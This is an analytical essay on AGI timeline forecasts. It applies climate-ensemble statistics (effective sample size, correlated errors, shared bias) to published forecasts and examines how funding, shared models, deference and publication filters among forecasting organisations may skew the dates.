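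The defence does show that the fourth premise is too strict. Knowing how the forecasts were selected is one way to justify an inference, but a well-tested relation between forecasts and outcomes can also justify one. The premise should require a justified statistical model of that relation, however someone arrives at it.

For AGI dates, that requirement is still hard to meet. In the fingerprinting case, researchers could choose between two relations because they had observations to check them against. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, explain why such a check isn't possible for the distant future. Weather forecasters can correct their models using an archive of past forecasts and outcomes. Climate modellers have no such archive, because they are predicting a state that the Earth has never been in while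 anyone was measuring. Stainforth and colleagues conclude that using past observations to turn model results into probabilities for the real world is misleading. Dethier accepts that projecting the future is riskier than fingerprinting, but replies that any prediction from a single model has the same problem.

AGI has not arrived, so forecasts of its date can't yet be checked, except for the few whose dates have passed. Forecasters have a growing archive for shorter-term questions, such as benchmark scores at the end of a year, and someone could use it to build and test a statistical model of forecast errors. Applying that model to AGI dates would assume that their errors follow the same pattern, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that accuracy on short, well-specified questions carries over.

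Some philosophers take a "possibilist" view of climate models, in which the models show what could happen but not how likely it is. A cautious reader might treat published AI forecasts the same way. Dethier (2023) objects in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* that this view leaves no way to correct for known biases, and the objection applies to AI forecasts as well. If forecasters have repeatedly underestimated near-term progress, that is a reason to adjust their next short-term forecasts, but forecasts read only as possibilities give no estimate to adjust.

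### Three faults in a collection

A good statistical model would have to describe how the forecasts' errors are related. Dethier attributes the usual complaints about climate ensembles to one problem, unrepresentative climate models. For someone using AI forecasts, separating poor coverage, dependence and shared bias is more useful, because each undermines different conclusions.

A collection has poor coverage when it leaves out possibilities that are plausible on present knowledge. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) attributes this fault to how climate models were developed. Modellers had built each model to be as accurate as possible, and by the time anyone wanted to use the models together to measure uncertainty, it was too late to build a suitable set. The same can happen with AI forecasts. Twelve people who all think that 2032 is the best guess and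 2060 is quite possible will publish twelve central dates near 2032. The average of those dates might be very good, but the range would be a poor guide to what could happen.

Forecasts are dependent when their errors have shared causes, which can happen even when coverage is good. Suppose ten of twelve forecasts are minor variants of one model and the other two lie at opposite extremes. The range might include everything plausible, but a reader who treated the forecasts as twelve independent opinions would count one model ten times.

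Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, give a definition that makes dependence easier to recognise. Two results A and B are independent, given the truth S, if

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S)

Two forecasts are independent if someone who already knew the truth would learn nothing about one by seeing the other. If people learned that AGI will arrive in 2045 and that one forecaster had predicted 2032, most would expect the next forecaster to have been too early as well, so for them the two forecasts are not independent.

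Shared bias means the forecasts are centred on the wrong value. Adding more forecasts of the same kind makes the average more precise but no closer to the truth. The three faults often occur together, but correcting one can leave the others uncorrected.

### The effective number of forecasts

Dependence is the easiest of the three to express as a number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the typical error of an average of n forecasts follows the same formula as for climate models, σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Setting this equal to σ/√m, the error of an average of m independent forecasts, and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasts:

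n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 12 forecasts and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective number of forecasts is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. A thirteenth forecast raises it by only about 0.01. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) reports the surprising result that an extra correlated expert adds "usually very little". The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many forecasts there are.

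The usual standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n forecasts. Dependence makes this too small for two reasons, and using the effective number in place of n corrects only the first. The average is less precise than the formula assumes, by a factor of √6.5, or 2.55, in this example. Also, an error that all the forecasts share moves them together, so s doesn't include it. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, show that correcting for this means dividing the observed variance by 1 − ρ, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2 when the correlation ρ is 0.5. Together, the two factors make the usual standard error about 3.6 times too small.

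| Correlation between errors | Effective number out of 12 | Upper limit for any number of forecasts | Usual standard error is too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | none | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

Suppose that 12 forecasts have an average date of 2040 and a standard deviation of seven years. If the forecasts are independent, the standard error is about two years and the 95% interval is roughly 2036 to 2044. If each pair of forecasts has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 7.3 years and the interval runs from about 2026 to 2054.

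The value of 0.5 is not entirely arbitrary, because it follows from a model that treats the truth as one more draw from the same distribution as the forecasts, as in the fingerprinting case. Each forecast's error is then the difference between two independent draws. Since every error includes the same draw for the truth, the correlation between any two errors is exactly 0.5. This model is more cautious than assuming that forecasts are scattered around the truth, and it implies that 12 forecasts are worth fewer than two forecasts with independent errors.

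Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, and nobody can estimate it from the dates alone. A standard deviation of seven years could come from independent forecasts with typical errors of seven years, or from forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 and typical errors of 22 years. Jewson and Hawkins had the same problem with 15 climate models. They considered it "effectively impossible" to estimate the correlation at the time, so they tried several values and said the true one might be as high as 0.99. They suggested estimating it properly by tuning each model only on data up to some past year and comparing its predictions for later years with what happened.

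Research on other kinds of forecast gives a rough idea of how correlated forecasters' errors might be. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people in a crowd. But some correlation between the models is unavoidable, because Spiro measured all their errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes. For example, three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. It is therefore unclear how comparable the human figures are. It is also unclear whether either set of figures applies to forecasts of dates decades away.

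Disagreement among forecasters also does not settle how good they are as a group. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed panels of experts whose answers could later be checked against the true values. The experts' central estimates were modestly dependent, and agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed.

### Independent forecasts that all miss

A low correlation does not protect against shared bias. Suppose twelve analysts all use the simplest time-horizon model, which assumes a constant doubling time, and agree that AI needs five more doublings to reach some threshold. Their estimates of the doubling time are independent draws from the range between four and seven months.

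Their forecasts will lie between 20 and 35 months, with an expected average of 27.5. The errors around that average are uncorrelated, so the effective sample size is the full 12 and the standard error is only about 1.3 months.

Suppose progress slows down, so that the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each one after it takes 50% longer than the last. Five doublings then take about 73 months. Every analyst is wrong by more than three years, and a thousand more analysts of the same kind would only bring the average closer to 27.5 months. If progress instead sped up, with each doubling taking 30% less time than the one before, it would reach the threshold after about 15 months, and all twelve forecasts would be too late.

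The analysts are independent with respect to their family of models but not with respect to the truth, because they all assume a constant doubling time. If that assumption is wrong, every forecast has the same large error. A correlation calculated within the family cannot detect this error, because the calculation first subtracts the family's average. All three of Spiro's language models had a bias of this kind. They overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the 0.77 does not include that shared tendency.

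The example also shows how coverage differs from bias. If a slowdown was plausible when the analysts made their forecasts, the collection had poor coverage whatever happened later, and an observer can criticise it for that today. The collection is biased only if the doubling time does change, so an observer has to wait for the outcome to be sure about its bias.

Annan and Hargreaves use the distinction to criticise attempts to correct climate ensembles by estimating an effective number of independent models. One estimate found that the 23 or so models in CMIP's third phase were equivalent to eight independent ones. If eight estimates were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the chance that all would fall on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The range of the models' climate sensitivities, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then have more than a 99% chance of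 containing the true value. Annan and Hargreaves find such confidence unrealistic because all the models share limitations. Reducing the number of models from 23 to eight accounts for duplication but still assumes that the eight are scattered evenly around the truth.

The equivalent mistake with AI forecasts would be to discard near-duplicates, count the remaining schools of thought, and treat their agreement as strong evidence. Removing duplicates is sensible, but the remaining schools may still agree because they all share an assumption.

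### Where the climate comparison fails

A brief web search found no published use of "ensemble of opportunity" for AI forecasts, though it could easily have missed one. Sarma and colleagues come close to the idea when they write that forecasting AGI from computing power resembles early climate projection, with high stakes, poorly understood dynamics and too few relevant events to learn from. The two fields also differ in ways that change the argument's conclusions.

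Climate modellers in a comparison project calculate the same quantities from the same inputs, whereas AI forecasters choose which events to forecast. Part of the spread in their dates therefore comes from different targets rather than disagreement. An average across targets doesn't estimate the date of any particular event, so someone has to match the definitions before asking whether the collection is a fair sample.

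Many AI forecasts, including the one on Metaculus, also have an advantage over a run of a climate model, because they give a full probability distribution. A climate run gives one possible future, so modellers learn about uncertainty by comparing runs and models. Forecasts with similar medians may still have tails that cover much later dates, which a plot of the medians would not show. The climate argument about poor coverage therefore applies fully to scenarios and single dates, but less to distributions. But a distribution from one model may still leave out structural uncertainty.

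AI forecasters also read one another, and can change their predicted date within minutes of reading somebody else's. Climate modellers share code and know each other's results, but a model's climate sensitivity emerges from a simulation that takes years to develop. AI forecasts are therefore probably more dependent than climate models, and their correlation can change whenever a forecast becomes famous. Reading other forecasts is not always harmful, since it also spreads evidence. Forecasts may also agree because separate lines of work reached the same conclusion, which Annan and Hargreaves do not count as dependence.

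Forecasters can now consult the same AI models too. Spiro tested for this influence by comparing Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the language models' answers, but movement towards the true outcomes explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as it estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. Its later forecasts also came from soon after the launch, when far fewer people used these systems.

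Many AI forecasts include steps that people can check within months, whereas Stainforth and colleagues note that a climate model becomes obsolete long before anyone can check its long-range predictions. With AI forecasts, researchers therefore have a better chance of building the kind of tested statistical model that Dethier's defence requires.

The last difference makes such a model harder to build. A climate projection does not change the physics of the atmosphere. It may persuade people to cut emissions, so climate scientists make projections conditional on a stated path of emissions. Stainforth and colleagues compare this approach to advising someone on the risk of drowning, which depends on whether the person chooses a shower, a pool or a beach with a strong undertow. An adviser can state the risk of each without predicting the choice. Some AI forecasts are conditional in the same way,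 including the AI Futures Project's, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Many others give a single date that already includes expectations about investment, regulation and public reaction.

AI forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target for the whole industry. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early AGI date could attract money and talent that help to bring AGI about sooner, or alarm governments into delaying it. A physicist who uses a pendulum to estimate the Earth's radius can treat the radius as fixed, because the readings don't change it. A statistical model of AI forecasts would need an extra term for what people do after reading them, and the size of that term would depend on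 which forecasts became well known.

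## Who makes AI forecasts and who pays for them

A small number of organisations produce most of the widely used AI forecasts and much of the data behind them. Several have the same funder, and people move between them. Shared money, data and staff can lead forecasts to have the same errors, although these ties don't in themselves make a forecast wrong. Some forecasts may also never be made because nobody pays for them.

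### The producers

Most regular producers of AI forecasts are small nonprofits. Epoch AI collects data on computing power and benchmark results and uses them to build models. METR measures time horizons, the AI Futures Project builds models and scenarios, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels, and AI Impacts organised the survey by Grace and colleagues. Metaculus collects forecasts from the public.

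Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has both produced and funded forecasts. Cotra developed biological anchors there, and in 2023 it published an extension by Tom Davidson in which AI speeds up AI research. It has also funded much forecasting by others. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus totaling $11,882,400. The largest was $5.5 million in May 2022. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, the aim was to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better planning tools in areas such as extreme risks from AI.

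Open Philanthropy has given the Forecasting Research Institute more, about $17.8 million in total. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records the largest award, $10.08 million over three years, made in February 2025. Open Philanthropy said an earlier $6.3 million was for forecasting as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk, and a further $1,071,000 was for a panel of AI experts who would forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. Four smaller awards make up the rest. These sums make Open Philanthropy a major supporter of both organisations, but they don't show what share of either one's income it supplied.

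METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) puts the award at about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. METR now names a long list of supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant, so it still depends partly on their cooperation.

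The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it doesn't name. In its fundraising text, it describes a donation as a bet on its team rather than on any specific activity. Donors therefore don't commission a particular forecast, although they can easily find out what the team expects before they give.

AI companies contribute forecasts mainly through statements by their leaders. Sarma and colleagues note that some of these leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Sales and investment fund these companies, and both are easier to get if people expect rapid progress. Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also comes from researchers at these companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

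Academic economists usually forecast productivity, wages and employment rather than the date of AGI. They often compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But an average of AGI dates leaves out economists who give no date, however relevant their work is to what AI will do.

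Public bodies are more often customers for AI forecasts than producers of them. The EU's AI Office has a contract with METR, and both it and the UK's science and technology department have consulted Epoch AI. When a government publishes a date, it may come from the same circle of people. A 2017 report from Finland's foreign ministry, cited in an online debate about Open Philanthropy's forecasts, mentioned a 50% chance of AGI before 2040. The ministry produced the report with two Oxford groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project.

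### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI publishes enough about its donors for a rough calculation of how much it depends on one of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more from June 2022 to October 2026. Adding up the stated amounts gives these totals:

| Donor | Stated donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
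| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

The 95.6% is a share of large donations with stated amounts, not of Epoch AI's income. The list gives no figure for a donation from Schmidt Sciences and leaves out small donations. It also gives no contract amounts, though Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and several investment firms.

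The organisation says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, which limits how much can come from contracts. If grants and donations make up more than half of its income, and the unlisted ones are small, its total income is less than twice $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving's share of that total would then be between 48% and 96%. The true share is probably well above 48%, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate it.

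A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up almost half of Coefficient Giving's total. That grant can't have paid for any earlier forecast, but Coefficient Giving's share is still 93.5% without that month's donations. Its share was 98.9% up to the end of 2023, the year of Epoch AI's literature review.

Among the five explicit models in that review, Epoch AI's staff gave 78% of the weight to two from their funder, Open Philanthropy: biological anchors and the model based on the long failure to build AI. This is weak evidence of favouritism, although it looks like a conflict of interest. Few other models existed, and the two gave such different dates that anyone who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would not have known which to favour.

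Others besides Coefficient Giving have an interest in the field. Aschenbrenner, who donated $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark, also wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that predicts AGI by 2027. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they will pay best in the futures where its work matters most. It therefore gains financially if AI does well.

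### Shared models and measurements

Forecasting from computing power has "few independent models and modelers", as Sarma and colleagues put it, and little independent checking. Usually one person or team builds an influential model, and nobody else systematically tries to reproduce its results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Biological anchors attracted thoughtful critics, but critics mostly argue about a model's assumptions and rarely build a rival model. Building one would better show how much the result depends on the original author's choices.

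Later forecasts often built on earlier ones. Davidson's model built on Cotra's, and Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has described his work as building on hers too. In a discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, he recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to a value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030, compared with Cotra's 2050. Another participant thought that Kokotajlo was giving Cotra too much credit and that his later models did not really build on hers.

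The example shows that two people can use the same spreadsheet and get dates 20 years apart. But if the spreadsheet leaves out something important, both forecasts will too. Kokotajlo also said that his intuitions play a central role and that a model helps him express, refine and sometimes change them. A model's output may therefore reflect the judgement its author would have given without it.

METR's time horizon is now probably the most important shared measurement. The AI Futures Project and Cotra have both based forecasts on it. Sarma and colleagues list time horizons among the indicators governments should monitor, and suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who once worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy named the biological anchors work and METR's time horizons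 as the main influences on his timeline.

An error in this measurement would bias all of these forecasts in the same direction. Suppose METR has overestimated how long its tasks take people, so that every time horizon is twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, because the error multiplies early and late measurements equally, but AI would need one more doubling than forecasters think to reach any given threshold. Forecasts that assume a doubling time of seven months would be seven months too early, and those that assume four months would be four months too early.

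Random error in a single measurement can be larger. The March estimate that surprised Cotra has a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years at seven months per doubling. Forecasters who fit a line to many AI systems are less exposed to such errors than those who start from the newest one, but fitting a line doesn't correct an error that affects the whole series.

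People and definitions also move between groups. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and then OpenAI before founding the project. Cotra now works at METR, which produces the time horizons she forecast. Ryan Greenblatt now works there too. He introduced a definition of AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project adopted it as a forecasting target. Such movement is normal in a small field and spreads knowledge, but a reader who counts organisations will overestimate the number of separate points of view.

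Even the review by Sarma and colleagues has some ties to the forecasts it assesses. They thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback, along with the AI sceptic Arvind Narayanan. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which the human researchers then checked and revised. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. RAND was also METR's partner in the project that the Audacious Project funded. RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings.

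### Deference to the same few people

Most people who state a timeline have not built a model. They read a few forecasts, talk to others and settle on a date. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022) raised the worry that people treat one another's dates as independent impressions when all their knowledge comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". They then become too confident because they mistake repetition of the same view for new evidence.

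Unequal influence makes the problem worse. Suppose a poll gets sincere answers from 100 people, each of whom has copied a date from one of ten forecasters, and the forecasters' errors are independent and equally large. If each forecaster has ten followers, the average of the 100 dates is as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasts. If 50 people copy the same forecaster and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the average is only as accurate as that of about 3.6 independent forecasts.

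In October 2022, Sam Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked users of LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum to name up to three people or sources to whom they deferred on AI timelines. Among the 91 respondents, the most common answers were Cotra and their own judgement. An analysis of the results, *AI timelines deference*, grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the biological anchors report into an "Open Philanthropy cluster" because their views were highly correlated. It put Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he co-founded, in another cluster.

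Anyone could take part, so the survey shows little about AI researchers in general. It may also have undercounted deference. A respondent who named a less famous person may have been deferring indirectly to Cotra if that person had relied on her work. People who claimed to use their own judgement could have started from a well-known forecast and adjusted it. People with their own models also had more reason to answer a survey about timelines, which would make deference look rarer than it was.

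Deference is often sensible, because a person with an hour to spare will usually get a better estimate by trusting someone who has spent a year on the problem. The post that raised the worry recommended that people say whom they were following, not that they stop deferring. If someone reports "Cotra's median, which I haven't checked", a reader can avoid counting Cotra twice.

### What funding can change

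Funding can change which forecasts exist without changing anybody's opinion, most clearly by affecting which questions people study. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million specifically for a public tracker of data centres. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments that compare language models with human forecasters, after inviting proposals for ways to test AI agents. Open Philanthropy placed its forecasting team in its portfolio on global catastrophic risks, so the team had an obvious reason to consider questions about dangerous AI.

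A funder can also influence the method. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress that turned out to greatly underestimate it. He disclosed on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy had paid for them, and guessed that its involvement mainly led him to use forecasters from the company Hypermind instead of its rival, Good Judgment. He added that the forecasters he got did not seem very good at AI questions, or else were not trying hard.

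This is an unusually specific account of how funding may have affected a result, but it rests on Steinhardt's recollection, and nobody knows what the other company's forecasters would have predicted. He also worked with some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and progress surprised them too. The case also suggests that grant lists can miss funding. Another participant searched Open Philanthropy's grants and found no sign that it had funded the forecasts, which Steinhardt thought was because Open Philanthropy had paid Hypermind directly.

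Funding's effects on hiring and survival are less visible. Excluding Coefficient Giving's money, the donations with stated amounts on Epoch AI's list total $2.2 million over a little more than four years, or about $500,000 a year. Without Coefficient Giving, its main funder, Epoch AI would still have its contracts and might find other donors, but it would presumably be much smaller. Some of its forecasts and some of the data that other forecasters use would not exist.

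Selective funding can shift the average forecast even if every forecaster is honest and no funder asks for a particular answer. Suppose ten groups want to work on timelines. Five expect AGI in 2032 and five in 2050, so their average is 2041. If funders keep four of the first five groups running but only one of the second five, the average of the remaining forecasts is about 2036, although no group has changed its forecast.

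Policies on editorial independence cannot prevent this kind of selection, because they protect a group's results from interference only after a funder has chosen the group. For example, Epoch AI asks before taking on a partner whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It says it discloses research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

Disclosure has also failed at least once. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed did not know this, and that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Outsiders therefore had reason to distrust the score, but the episode did not establish that OpenAI had misused its access.

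Groups with the same funder do disagree. The median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and from Metaculus are about 20 years apart, although both organisations received millions from Open Philanthropy. Different targets and conditions explain part of that gap. Staff within a group disagree too. For example, Epoch AI's staff gave very different weights to biological anchors. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

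This disagreement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not require a particular date. It is weaker evidence against selection, because a funder could support forecasters who disagree with one another but whose dates are still, on average, earlier or later than those of the people it doesn't support. Detecting this would require knowing what dates unfunded applicants expected, which none of the funders' grant records include.

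### The dispute over the direction of bias

One of the best-known critics of Open Philanthropy accuses it of pushing AI timelines later. One could also suspect funders of pushing them earlier, because a grantmaker that worries about dangerous AI has reasons to support people who expect it soon, and an early date makes the work look more urgent.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy's AI timelines were too long and that these mistaken beliefs controlled its funding. His main example was Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was 30 years away. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the report was representative of their views and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. He wrote in the discussion that researchers also knew "where their bread is buttered". MIRI had sought money from Open Philanthropy, so he was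 not a neutral observer, but he asked insiders to contradict him and many replied.

Some said he had the beliefs wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Open Philanthropy's own reports also disagreed. One participant recalled that, compared with biological anchors, the model based on past failures gave much later dates and Davidson's gave much earlier ones.

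Others accepted this description of the funder's beliefs but denied that those beliefs determined its grants. Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He replied that a 10% chance was enough to justify urgent action, and that he had spent a lot of time working out what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. Another participant believed most of the AI safety funding was aimed at futures with timelines shorter than 30 years, because staff thought they could do more good in those futures. If so, the grants were a poor guide to what the funder considered likely.

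The charge that grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear was also disputed. The researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy remembered asking one of the funder's staff for an opinion. The staff member declined because Open Philanthropy did not want grantees to fit their views to its own. The researcher found the refusal frustrating. He conceded that people may have conformed anyway, but thought they did so more because of Open Philanthropy's reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

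The best evidence in the exchange is a comparison of numerical forecasts. In 2020, biological anchors predicted that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy supported, predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If the superforecasters had been trying to agree with the funder, or if the funder had selected them for agreement, their numbers should have been much higher. The participant who cited these forecasts thought a simpler explanation was that most people, including superforecasters, had underestimated AI in the 2020s.

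Yudkowsky answered that an institution can signal which kind of disagreement it would welcome. He pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to challenge its views on AI and, he said, gave all the prize money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He suggested that the superforecasters may have sensed that they should differ from the funder in that direction. His opponent replied that one could just as easily argue the reverse, that the funder wants others to hold more extreme views so that its own views look moderate.

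Yudkowsky's answer makes the theory compatible with almost any result. If forecasts that match the funder's and forecasts that differ from it both count as evidence of influence, the forecasts can't test the theory. The contest is better evidence, because judges chose the winners and outsiders can compare the winning entries with the losing ones. But it is only one contest, and the prizes may have gone to the best arguments submitted. Yudkowsky said he should "update somewhat" towards the view that the superforecasters had delivered an honest but terrible forecast.

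Davidson's model pointed to faster progress than biological anchors, and Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Someone who had worked on the model's engineering said that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that Davidson spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback, and that the report was almost final well before the launch. A delay of that length is normal for a long technical report, so there is no need to suppose, as a cynic might, that Open Philanthropy held the model back until forecasts of early dates became respectable.

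Even the claim that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late is still disputed. Another participant thought that prominent people in AI safety now more often erred by expecting AGI too soon, and cited *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* as examples. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software able to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year. Barnett's own median for that was still around 2045.

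## Which forecasts reach publication

Many people with an opinion about when AGI will arrive never publish it, and those who do may tend to expect AGI earlier or later than the rest. Like selective funding, this can shift the average date in a review even if every forecast in it is honest.

### From private belief to review

A belief about when AGI will arrive has to pass six filters before it can affect an average of published dates. The person who holds it has to enter a field where others will treat their opinion as expert (entry), turn a vague expectation into a date (formulation), and decide that the date is worth stating in public (disclosure). An editor or journalist then has to find it interesting enough to print (attention), someone who compiles forecasts has to recognise it as one (recording), and a reviewer has to accept it as detailed enough to include (admission). At each filter,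 someone who expects AGI in 2030 may have a better or worse chance of passing than someone who expects it in 2070.

The first detailed analysis of such filters was AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from May 2015. The first filter it describes is disclosure. People are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it, which is presumably why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This should favour both very early and very late dates, though in 2015 an early date was probably more surprising. The Metaculus median is now around 2030, so a forecast of 2070 may surprise people who follow the subject more than a forecast of 2032 would, and this filter may no longer favour early dates.

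Worry affects which forecasts people disclose and which ones get attention. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to talk about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. Unlike surprise, worry favours early dates whatever the audience already believes.

Compilers can also add bias if they record people who say AI will arrive by some year and ignore people who say it won't. Mitch Kapor publicly bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A dataset commissioned by MIRI counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several predictions of 70 years from a group that had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The dataset included only the "within 70 years" answers, so the recorded date depended mostly on the year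 in the question.

Even a careful compiler will miss some opinions that AI will not arrive by a given date, because they are never published. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, so a compiler finds only five forecasts, all earlier than 2050.

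A companion analysis, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, argues that people who are optimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as temperament, are more likely to join the field, and that the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI in particular. Experts should then give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they acquired the same knowledge. AI Impacts applies this argument only to forecasts based on personal judgement, since anyone can check an explicit procedure for bias. But explicit models also need judgement. For example, Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same spreadsheet and got medians 20 years apart.

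### Gaps between groups

To look for these effects, AI Impacts edited MIRI's dataset, removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way. The edited version has 65 predictions instead of 95. For each person, AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which the person had implied that human-level AI would probably exist. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives these results for statements made since 2000:

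| Group | Number of statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The two groups of researchers are 18 years apart. The futurists and the "others" are too few to show much.

A group of optimists biases a collection of predictions only if it makes more than its share of them. AGI researchers made almost a third of these 41 statements, although they were surely a small part of the AI field. Weighting the two researcher medians by number of statements gives an average of 2043, while weighting them by share of the field would give 2050 if AGI researchers were 5% of it. AI Impacts estimated that aggregated predictions were too early "by roughly decades", but the excess of AGI researchers accounts for only about seven years in this calculation. A larger figure depends on the gap between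 AI researchers and everyone else, and the dataset had very few people from whom to estimate that gap.

Expertise could produce the same gaps. People who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they understand it better, in which case their forecasts deserve more weight. AI Impacts acknowledged this and added that wishful thinking could make a group too optimistic even without selection. It therefore treated the gaps as rough upper limits on the selection bias.

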